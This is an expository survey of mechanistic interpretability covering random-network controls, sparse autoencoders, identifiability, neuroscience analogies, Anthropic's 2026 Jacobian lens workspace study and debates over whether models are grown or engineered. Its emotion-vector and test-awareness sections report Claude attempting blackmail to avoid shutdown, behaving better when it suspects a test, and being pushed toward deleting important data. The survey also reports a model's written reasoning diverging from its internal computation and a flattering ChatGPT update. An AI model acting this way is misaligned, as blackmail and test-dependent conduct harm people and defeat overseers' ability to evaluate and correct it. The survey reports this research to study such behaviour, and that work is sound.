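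*p*ₖ ≤ (*k*/10,000) × 0.05

They then accept the first *k* features. For example, they can accept 40 features only if the fortieth *p*-value is no higher than 0.0002. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the findings will be false.

Interpretability researchers often run no formal test. They look through features until they find some that seem to fit, which carries the same risk of false findings but leaves no record of how many features they rejected.

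### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper by Méloux and colleagues (2025), applies the salmon study's lesson to neural networks. The equivalent of the dead fish is a network with random weights. Running an interpretability method on such a network shows what results the method produces when there is no learned mechanism to find.

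Méloux and colleagues collect examples from most of the interpretability methods in use. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influence a network's output, could still look plausible after the network's weights had been randomised. Probes have recovered grammatical information from random networks with surprisingly high accuracy. In an earlier study of toy networks, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations of the same network, even when its weights were random. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that causal abstraction, a method for matching a network to a proposed algorithm, can in general produce explanations for random networks too.

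Sparse autoencoders have had the most thorough test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each of 100 sampled features, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. The scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random networks in the largest model, but trained networks did better in the smallest models. When the researchers replaced the words with fresh noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

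However, the features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They kept parts of it at or near their random starting values and compared the results with those of fully trained autoencoders:

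| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a chosen concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three found only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%, nearly all of them common ones. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true features.

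### Testing against a random network

To correct for this, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on many random versions of a network and asking how often they do as well as the real one. With *B* random versions, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below that threshold if none of them matches the trained one.

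Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, with probes on 100 random versions of it. Probes on the trained model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones at every layer, far better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the random versions, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

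A third test gave a more encouraging result. In a small Pythia model, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude using only the numbers that represent their names, before any layer had processed them. Passing these numbers through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

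Unlike the dead salmon, a random network responds to its input. Although it has learned nothing, different words still produce different activations, and a probe can use those differences. Méloux and colleagues accept that BERT's other layers contain information about parts of speech, much of which was already present in the representations of the words. Random networks are therefore a good control for claims about what a model computes, but a poor one for claims that its activations contain the information.

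### When several explanations fit

Errors from multiple comparisons are easy to fix with a standard correction. Méloux and colleagues are more concerned that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, single out one value for it. Méloux and colleagues argue that most questions in interpretability do not meet this condition.

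Their smallest example is a network with one input, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. They could also force A or B to be 1, whatever the input, and check whether the circuit predicts the result.

| Proposed circuit | Same output with the rest switched off? | Predicts the result of forcing A to 1? | Predicts the result of forcing B to 1? |
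|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| B alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

The usual test supports three explanations equally well. If we prefer the smallest circuit, two remain, A alone and B alone, and we can't choose between them because the parts are interchangeable. Neither correctly describes the whole network. Forcing each part to 1 identifies the right answer, but only because we already know that there are two pathways and how to separate them. Finding the right experiment is the main difficulty in a large model, where a backup may work on some prompts and not on others.

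Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate. Researchers should first state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the smallest average error over the questions *q*:

*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of the error between the network's answer and the answer *e* gives

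Researchers should report how much error remains, how much the result changes with different data or random starting points, and which alternative explanations they have ruled out. If several explanations fit, they should report all of them. Researchers can still choose questions that favour their own explanation, but readers can at least see the choice.

Méloux and colleagues argue that identifiability matters most to researchers who believe each network implements one true algorithm and want to find it, because without identifiability the evidence can't single that algorithm out. They exempt exploratory work from this requirement, since it aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. The exemption allows for the qualitative studies that Olah and Jermyn defended, as long as nobody presents an interesting pattern as a confirmed mechanism.

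### Borrowing the controls as well

These critics want interpretability researchers to borrow more from neuroscience, including the standards that neuroscientists adopted after their own failures. Vilas and colleagues complain that many researchers treat finding a part with a causal effect as an explanation. Neuroscientists had done the same with speech. They had long known which brain circuits were involved, but understood what each did only after theorists proposed the steps that speech processing requires.

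Vilas and colleagues recommend working at all three of Marr's levels, so that a theory of the task suggests what to look for in the network, and findings in the network limit which theories are plausible. They are wary of working up from the smallest parts without a theory. Supporters of large brain-mapping projects had hoped that detailed wiring diagrams would reveal how the brain produces thought, and critics say the projects promised too much. Researchers who claim to have no theory still make assumptions when they choose which parts to examine and which behaviours to test, and Vilas and colleagues think these assumptions are harder to check when they are unstated.

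Hu and colleagues turn similar lessons into five principles. They first warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it. For example, activation patching can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the prompt.

Their first principle is to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. Researchers could still tell from activity in the prefrontal cortex which task an animal was doing, even after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to that task. Researchers should also distinguish information that is present from information the system uses. Many areas of the human visual system contain information about what kind of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of them predicts how the person will classify it.

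The third principle is to distinguish having an effect from having a particular role, which the songbird experiments failed to do. The fourth is to find out how the parts depend on one another, as Li and colleagues did in a 2016 experiment on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of its motor cortex predicts which movement it will make. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Evidently, each side can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other.

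An experiment on one side alone could not have shown this. The equivalent experiment in a language model would ablate a layer and its backup separately, then together. McGrath and colleagues had called for more experiments with several ablations at once.

The last principle is to look for what stays the same across different networks or stages of training, and then reconsider the original choice of parts. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training while the components implementing it changed. In that case, the algorithm is a better unit of explanation than the components.

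Neither proposal comes with evidence that following it leads to better explanations. Neuroscience is also an imperfect model, since its problems continued after the salmon study. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found common procedures for analysing brain scans still produced too many false positives, and a 2020 study in which different teams reached different results from the same data.

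But controls are much easier to run in a neural network than in a brain. Anyone with a copy of a model can randomise its weights, whereas nobody can make a second salmon brain with the same anatomy and random connections. Some of the controls that Méloux and colleagues recommend, such as shuffling the labels or randomising a single block of the network, take no more computing than running the model once.

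## A theory of the human mind applied to Claude: the workspace study (2026)

Vilas and colleagues had wanted interpretability researchers to start from a theory of what a system does, instead of working up from its parts. In July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team tried this with a theory of human consciousness. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that a small part of Claude's internal activity plays much the same role as the thoughts a person can put into words. Earlier work had compared features with cells and circuits with wiring, while this comparison concerns the organisation of a whole mind.

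### What a mind can report

People are aware of very little of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, gives the examples of posture and breathing, which the brain controls without our noticing. We can, however, describe and change a plan about where to go shopping. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain this difference.

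The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processes, such as those for vision and movement, which run in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them, including the ones that produce speech. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe two signs of this in the brain. One is limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can miss another in plain sight. The other is ignition, a nearly all-or-nothing response. A faint stimulus causes a small wave of activity that soon dies away, but a slightly stronger one sets off lasting activity across much of the brain about a quarter of a second later.

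Information in the workspace is what philosophers call access conscious, meaning that a person can report it, reason with it and act on it. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. Gurnee and colleagues studied only access and took no position on whether Claude feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, expect the question of felt experience to disappear once scientists explain access in enough detail.

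Anthropic invited several responses to the study and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced. They remain highly uncertain whether Claude has felt experience, which may require a living body or something else that Claude lacks.

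### The Jacobian lens

To look for a workspace, the team needed to find what Claude could report but had not yet said, so they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. Here the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at some layer, and the outputs are the numbers at the last layer, which the model uses to calculate a score for every word it could say.

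Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and we measured how strongly each affects the score for "France" on three prompts about wine:

| Prompt | Effect of number 1 on "France" | Effect of number 2 on "France" |
|---|---|---|
| About champagne | 2 | 3 |
| About Rioja | 2 | −2 |
| About Chianti | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

The second number might stand for wine, which makes "France" more likely only when the wine is French. Averaging removes this effect and leaves (2, 0) as the direction for "France". If the two activations are 0.5 and 4, the reading for "France" is 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 1. The direction from the champagne prompt alone, (2, 3), would have given 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 13, and we would have mistaken a representation of wine for one of France.

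The real lens averages over 1,000 passages of text. It also averages over every position *t* in a passage and every position *t′* from there onwards, because Claude may say the word later:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(last layer, *t′*) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, *t*)

lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

Here *h* is the residual stream and *W* is the model's own table for turning the last layer's output into word scores. The remaining steps rescale the numbers and turn the scores into probabilities. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and reads every layer as if it were the last.

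The result is one direction for each token in the vocabulary, which on average makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for everything that combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can express. J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations.

### Reading, inserting and replacing concepts

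Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the simplest one, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

The lens finds directions that affect what Claude says, so this result is not surprising. In a better test, the team represented each concept without the lens, using the average of Claude's activations when it was asked about the concept, and split this representation into the part inside J-space and the rest. The part inside J-space made up only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the team swapped the rest at the same strength.

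The researchers also told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. When they added the "lightning" direction while Claude was processing the question, Claude named lightning when it reported what it had detected, but didn't mention it earlier in its reply. This worked for most of the concepts they tried. A direction that simply forced Claude to say "lightning" would probably have made it say the word sooner.

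Next the team replaced intermediate steps that Claude never states. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal as a spider, and "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The Dallas experiment of 2025 had used the same approach on one prompt, and the team now tried it on 50. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 70% of prompts on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

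Such a swap could work only because the direction for "ant" already contained a little of the answer "6". To test this, the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Claude uses the step before it has worked out the answer.

In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked, Claude then gave the franc instead of the peseta as the country's currency before the euro, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an example of a famous author. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

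The same replacement did not always work for every kind of question. When the team swapped countries, months, animals or number words across 16 kinds of question, Claude gave the answer that matched the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

### Which results needed the brain theory?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offers a plainer explanation in the external commentary. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to keep the 7 somewhere. If many circuits produce or use the same concept, sharing one direction for it is efficient. Nanda calls this a working memory and finds the evidence for it overwhelming. We should expect the results of the spider and currency experiments from any shared store of this kind, whether or not it resembles anything in the brain. Nanda does not judge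 the comparison with a global workspace, and warns that it is easy to read too much into an interpretation made after seeing the results.

The brain theory is more useful in predicting that routine processing will bypass the workspace. Language models keep track of how many characters a line contains so that they can break it in the right place. These counts appeared in the lens when the team asked Claude for them, but not while Claude was continuing a text. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65 but did not move the line break. If the line break had also moved, that would have counted against the workspace account. The result doesn't rule out Nanda's explanation, though, because he expects that a value used by only one circuit will stay out of the shared store.

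It is also hard to say in advance which tasks are routine. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, Claude's scores on multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed, while its translations became worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Someone sorting the tasks beforehand could easily have classed the exam as needing deliberate thought. The team admit they cannot yet predict which tasks will use J-space, and suggest defining automatic tasks as those that don't, but then the prediction could never fail.

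Ignition was a riskier prediction, since a shared store could work without switching abruptly from one content to another. The first draft of the paper had not shown ignition, and Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test using stimuli of graded strength. The team then blended the input for two countries in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, they settled close to one country or the other. A blend that persisted into the later layers would have been evidence against ignition.

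Here a brain theory suggested an experiment that interpretability researchers might not otherwise have run. However, the switch occurred in the activations as a whole, and J-space was only somewhat quicker to show it. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Janiak and colleagues, who had already found such sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. The switch may come from how deep networks sort inputs into categories, whether or not they have a workspace.

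Another test was based on experiments on conscious control, in which people have to hold back an obvious answer. Claude read about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name the implied country, but Claude wrongly answered "France" about five times as often when it had to name a different one.

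The evidence on capacity is mixed. About 25 directions were active at a time, but many were variations on one idea. When Claude read a long list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any point, and one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items. Claude could hold two concepts at once, but it had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept. Claude can also use attention to look up anything earlier in the text, so it depends much less than a person does on keeping things in mind.

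### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims about Claude. They accept the first, that it has some representations it can report and use flexibly. They are less sure of the second, that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The third is that Claude has a workspace in the full sense, which would also have to connect specialised modules and broadcast the same information to each. Gurnee and colleagues found no clear evidence of such modules and do not know what causes a representation to enter J-space. A single pass through the model also lacks the feedback loops that sustain the brain's workspace.

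The evidence for broadcast has another weakness. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's MLP layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. But the lens picks out directions by their influence on what comes later, so Butlin and colleagues would expect these directions to have large effects even if each worked through a separate mechanism.

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the attention heads that pass J-space content from one word to another. Switching off the 1% of heads that did this most faithfully cut reports of planted concepts from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads caused no such drop. Butlin and colleagues still call this inconclusive, because the heads were selected on average scores and may carry only fragments of J-space.

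In one experiment, with part of J-space removed, Claude described its own stream of consciousness in flat, mechanical language. It used the same kind of language to describe a person who had just opened a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. Claude evidently draws on J-space to write about experience in general, so the result provides little evidence about whether Claude has felt experience itself.

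### Replications and better lenses

Nanda and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and consider the core claims replicated. For example, they could read and replace unspoken concepts in multilingual prompts. But on questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris share a general direction for "Frenchness". The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, perhaps because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is weaker than Claude.

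The Jacobian lens did worse in a test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that on one measure it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers, and that fitting it to 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference. The lens therefore cannot be relied on in every language model, but this doesn't contradict the results on Claude, since Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and leave open whether small ones have a workspace at all.

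Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits of their lens. It has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". It lists concepts without showing how they fit together, and some of its readings make no sense.

Other researchers have since improved the J-lens. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the calculation passes backwards through the network so that fewer errors build up. The R-lens gives clearer readings in early layers and finds some relevant concepts that the original misses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026 that some positions in the text contribute very noisy measurements, which corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and gives little or no weight to clusters that produce poor readings. It found the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning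 more reliably than either earlier lens.

These corrections affect the comparison with the brain as well as the quality of the readings. Gurnee and colleagues found almost nothing in the first third of the model, and could not tell whether those layers had no reportable content or the lens had failed to read it. The R-lens results make it more plausible that the lens missed at least some content there. However, the measurement of the blended countries, which did not depend on the lens, also showed a change at about 38% of the model's depth.

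### Emotion vectors

Researchers can also attach a psychological label to a single direction without borrowing a whole theory. Earlier in 2026, in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic derived "emotion vectors" by averaging Claude's activations on text that expressed each emotion. They tracked these vectors in a fictional scenario in which Claude learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The "desperation" vector grew stronger as the deadline approached. Strengthening that vector made Claude more likely to attempt blackmail, while strengthening the "calm" vector made it more likely to accept the shutdown.

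The interventions support the claim that these directions influence behaviour, but they don't show that Claude feels desperate. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or Claude itself.

Gurnee and colleagues used a similar scenario to study whether Claude recognises when it is being tested. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before Claude answered. Removing the directions for those words cut the share of responses in which Claude called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180. The obvious interpretation is that Claude had behaved well partly because it suspected a test. Nanda points out that the intervention may instead have stopped Claude from writing words such as "test", which would change everything it wrote afterwards.

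Everyday associations can also mislead researchers about what an emotion vector does. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that vectors for positive emotions tended to make harmful actions, such as deleting important data, more likely, although a reader might expect them to make a model safer.

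## The objection that networks are engineered systems

Companies design neural networks, collect the data and pay for the training. Comparisons with cells, lesions and the conscious mind all treat a network as something that researchers came across and have to study from scratch, and a critic can reasonably ask why. Published versions of this objection concern what developers already know about a model, whether they could build one that is easier to understand, who is responsible for what it does, and what biological words imply.

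### What developers know about a model

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe the training of a network in terms of four ingredients. The architecture is the arrangement of simple operations that turns an input into an output. The data are the training examples, and the task is a measure of the network's error on them. The learning rule determines how the parameters change at each step. In its simplest form, with θ for all the parameters, *L* for the error and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, it is

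θ(next) = θ(now) − η × (slope of *L* at θ(now))

Developers choose all four. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden," whereas scientists who study other complex systems usually have to infer the governing equations from observations. They use this to argue for a mathematical theory of training, not to attack the biological framing. But if everything that produces a model is on record, it seems perverse to begin by dissecting the trained model.

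Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* reports a blunter version of this objection. An anonymous reviewer criticised Trott's manuscript on how language models work out the meaning of words in context, saying that the field already knew more or less how transformers (the standard architecture for language models) work and didn't need more research on the question. Trott doubts that many researchers agree, but the reviewer was making a normal assumption about machines. Even if we can't explain how a toaster oven works, we assume that someone can.

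### Grown, not built

Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic gives the usual reply in O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*. Programmers write down by hand what a program should do in each case, but nobody did this for a language model, which Ameisen calls "almost grown". Developers train it to improve at tasks without knowing how it ends up performing them. Ameisen's team therefore studies a model as people would study a mouse, rather than as they would usually analyse a program. The team looks for parts that respond in particular contexts, then switches them off to see what stops working.

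Wattenberg's tomato plant illustrates the same point, which led Neel Nanda and two colleagues to place interpretability closer to natural science than to engineering. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the field a "strange science". Interpretability researchers have the exact mathematics from the start and need observations to make sense of it, whereas natural scientists usually observe something first and then look for mathematics to describe it.

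Trott illustrates the gap with an imaginary machine of cogs and levers. Engineers train it to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes in response to different inputs. It gets very good at this, and the engineers are surprised to find that it has also learned to drive backwards and forwards at the right moments. They know exactly what they trained it to do and how, but not why it can drive or which cogs are involved. Similarly, developers train language models to predict words, and the models also acquire abilities that the developers didn't set out to produce.

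The reply depends on separating the parts of a system that people design from the parts that training produces:

| Part of the system | What determines it | What developers know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Developers | All of it |
| Task and learning rule | Developers | All of it |
| Training data | Developers select it, mostly from other people's writing | Any single example, but no simple description of the whole |
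| Parameters | Training | Every value |
| Features and circuits | Training | What researchers have found so far |

All of a network's parameters are known, but nobody designed them, so access to them doesn't by itself settle whether the objection is right. Jonas and Kording studied a microprocessor that had a blueprint and an adder its designers had put there on purpose, but no blueprint exists for the way Claude adds 36 and 59.

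This reply gives researchers a reason to look inside a model but does not assure them that they will understand what they find. Engineers usually divide a machine into parts that they can think about separately, but training only has to reduce the error and may not produce such parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise well. They call it a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

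Trott also has reservations about the slogan. It quickly conveys that people can create something without fully understanding it, but it doesn't convey what they fail to understand. Trott prefers to explain that without a metaphor.

### Where the design explains a finding, and where it doesn't

In Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, the network's design explains a finding. Cammarata blames the illegible neurons in the last layer on flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and on weak tools that made the problem look worse than it was. A better architecture was enough to make that layer legible in his retrained version.

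Anyone who had catalogued the original layer as a naturalist catalogues a species could have mistaken a design fault for a general fact about networks, which supports the critics. But the architecture had been public for years, and researchers who knew it well still didn't deduce the cause from it. Cammarata had to train new networks and look at their neurons to find it.

In another case, the design explains only a small part of the finding. Ameisen's team asked Claude who Michael Jordan is, and then asked about "Michael Batkin", a name they had made up. Claude answered the first question and said it didn't know the answer to the second. Developers train models not to invent facts, so we would expect them to decline some questions. But at least two mechanisms would meet that goal equally well. The model could answer by default and decline when a name is unfamiliar, or decline by default and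 answer when a name is familiar.

The team found the second arrangement inside the model. One group of neurons promotes "I don't know" for any question about a person, and another group, which responds to well-known names, switches the first group off. When the researchers forced the second group on for an unknown person, Claude made up an answer. Ameisen says some ordinary hallucinations happen the same way, when the model wrongly treats a name as familiar and answers without having the facts. No developer specified this mechanism, and reading the training procedure would not have revealed it.

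Reasoning from a network's design can also produce explanations that fit the findings only after the fact. Ameisen reports that the same neurons respond to "Somebody is tall" and its French translation, and calls this clearly efficient, since there is no reason for a model to store every concept twice. But according to Quanta Magazine, researchers have also found models with many independent clusters of components that all do the same thing, and models that use different procedures for variations of a single task for no apparent reason. Nobody would have predicted either finding from the pressure to use limited space efficiently, which explains shared concepts well only because researchers had already found them.

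Engineers do know a network's architecture and training data, and researchers have good reason to check both before they announce a discovery. But knowing the design is not a good argument against studying the network's internals, because several different mechanisms can fit the same design.

### Building models that are easier to read

Biologists have to study a tomato plant as it is, but developers could train a different model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish attempts to interpret "black box" models from attempts to create models that are interpretable by design. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

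The blogger hisku, in *The Interpretability Illusion*, extends the argument to the insides of neural networks, starting from a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues. They showed that a network can't be relied on to separate the underlying factors in unlabelled data unless its designers build in a preference for how to do so. For example, a network could store positions on a map as distances north and east, or as distances north-east and south-east. Both versions contain the same information, so training on the data alone may not favour the one that people find natural. If interpretability works in the same way, developers who want readable internals will have to train for them. Another hisku essay, *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, adds that explanations made after training can be incomplete or wrong, and can fail when something works against them.

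The small network that stored three colours in two neurons shows how such a preference might limit a network. A designer could require each neuron to respond to only one colour. The network would then be easy to read, but it would have to drop the third colour or get a third neuron. A similar rule could make a large model perform worse, or require it to be bigger and more expensive.

Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is encouraging because its legibility seems to have required no tradeoff. Other engineers had introduced the architectural changes to help deep layers learn, and readable neurons were an unintended benefit. But InceptionV1 is an image classifier, and small by current standards. If his claim that ordinary language models already have mostly legible neurons holds up, designing networks for legibility is also less urgent.

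Remaking a model doesn't remove the need to study it. A designer can require neurons to be selective without deciding what they will respond to or how they will work together, and someone would still have to find that out. In practice, remaking a model and studying it also depend on each other. Ameisen compares interpretability tools to a debugger, which lets a programmer see the state of a running program. A programmer who finds a faulty line can correct it, but a developer who finds a faulty mechanism mostly has to retrain the model on different examples. Ameisen likens this to examining a child's brain but being able to change only the school curriculum. Developers can therefore remake a model, but indirectly, and they need to look inside it again to see what the new training did.

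### Who answers for the result

Another complaint is that biological language hides the people behind a model, though published versions mostly concern language that compares AI to humans. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that human-like descriptions lead the public to treat AI systems as independent decision-makers rather than tools that people and institutions build, refine and deploy. Times Higher Education's *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning* gives the example of saying "Grok is racist" about the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The article says that "Responsibility drifts" when such phrases make it easier to ignore the choices that companies made.

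In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) object to mistaking a feat of engineering for a human speaker. They argue that many claims about what language models can do rest on the unfounded assumptions that a language is a complete thing a model could capture and that data could contain all of it.

These critics' argument applies only partly to comparisons with cells or tomato plants, which none of them discusses. People who talk about a model as a person may credit it with decisions that its developers made. Calling it a plant instead risks suggesting that nobody made any decisions.

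Saying that a model is grown describes how its mechanisms came about, but doesn't excuse anyone for the decisions around them. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is a good example. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* recounts how the chatbot began to flatter its users excessively and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem came to light only when users reported it, and the company had little insight into what its training was changing inside the model. Probably nobody designed a mechanism for flattery, but OpenAI decided what to reward in training, which tests to run and when to release the update. Dog breeders can't explain a dog's brain either, and we still hold them responsible for which animals they breed and sell.

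The critics have a stronger case when researchers slip from biology into psychology. In the O'Reilly interview, Ameisen describes cases in which a model writes out a calculation step by step while its internal activity shows that it is guessing, and says that the model "could be lying to you". This mismatch matters to anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning, but it is not enough evidence of the intention to deceive that "lying" implies.

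Research on mechanisms can also make vague terms more precise. Brookings objects that the word "hallucination" covers problems as different as missing sources, unclear prompts and manipulated training data. The experiment with Michael Batkin identified one specific cause of hallucination, which gives developers something definite to fix.

### What "function" and "evolved" imply

Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a noise. On a common account, natural selection explains the difference, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring and the noise was a by-product. Interpretability researchers also use the word "function". Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system, and so to produce suitable behaviour. But a language model has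 no parents or offspring, and its learning rule repeatedly adjusts a single set of parameters.

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, makes the closest published argument in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She agrees that training is not literally evolution, but objects that researchers look only at the finished model, find a part that seems to have a purpose and tell a "just-so story" about it, like Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots. Some parts may have helped earlier in training and since become useless, like the human tailbone. Others may be side effects that never did anything. Language models initially behave much like simple tables of which words tend to follow which, and only later pick up grammatical patterns. Saphra suggests that some of the early machinery may remain, but doesn't measure how common such leftovers are.

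In one of her examples, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure also tend to have similar representations in a language model. Researchers have taken this as evidence that the model organises sentences hierarchically, with phrases inside larger phrases. But "football" and "match" may have similar representations simply because they often occur together, while "uncle" and "football" rarely do. It is hard to tell from the finished model which explanation is right. Evidence from training favours the hierarchical explanation, at least for some models, because models learn relations between nearby words first, and learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

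Saphra therefore wants researchers to repeat their analyses on copies of the model saved at several points during training, which are available for some open models. She accepts that many simple claims don't need this, and that claims about causes still require interventions.

Saphra still looks to biology for a model, but she told Quanta Magazine (2025) that interpretability should take its cue from evolutionary biology instead of neuroscience. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In Saphra's version, nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the learning rule described above with each step calculated from a small random sample of the data.

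The word "function" does little harm when it means a part's current effect on the model's behaviour, since researchers can test that by switching the part off. It is misleading when it implies that training produced or kept the part because of that effect. That implication has some basis, because training changes parameters according to their influence on the error, but researchers need a record of the training to tell whether it is true of a particular part.

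### Looking for laws of learning

Some researchers start with the training process and look for general laws, as physicists do. The temperature and pressure of a litre of gas are enough to predict a good deal about it, even though nobody can follow every molecule. A comparable theory of neural networks would describe a few quantities measured over the whole network, rather than individual features and circuits.

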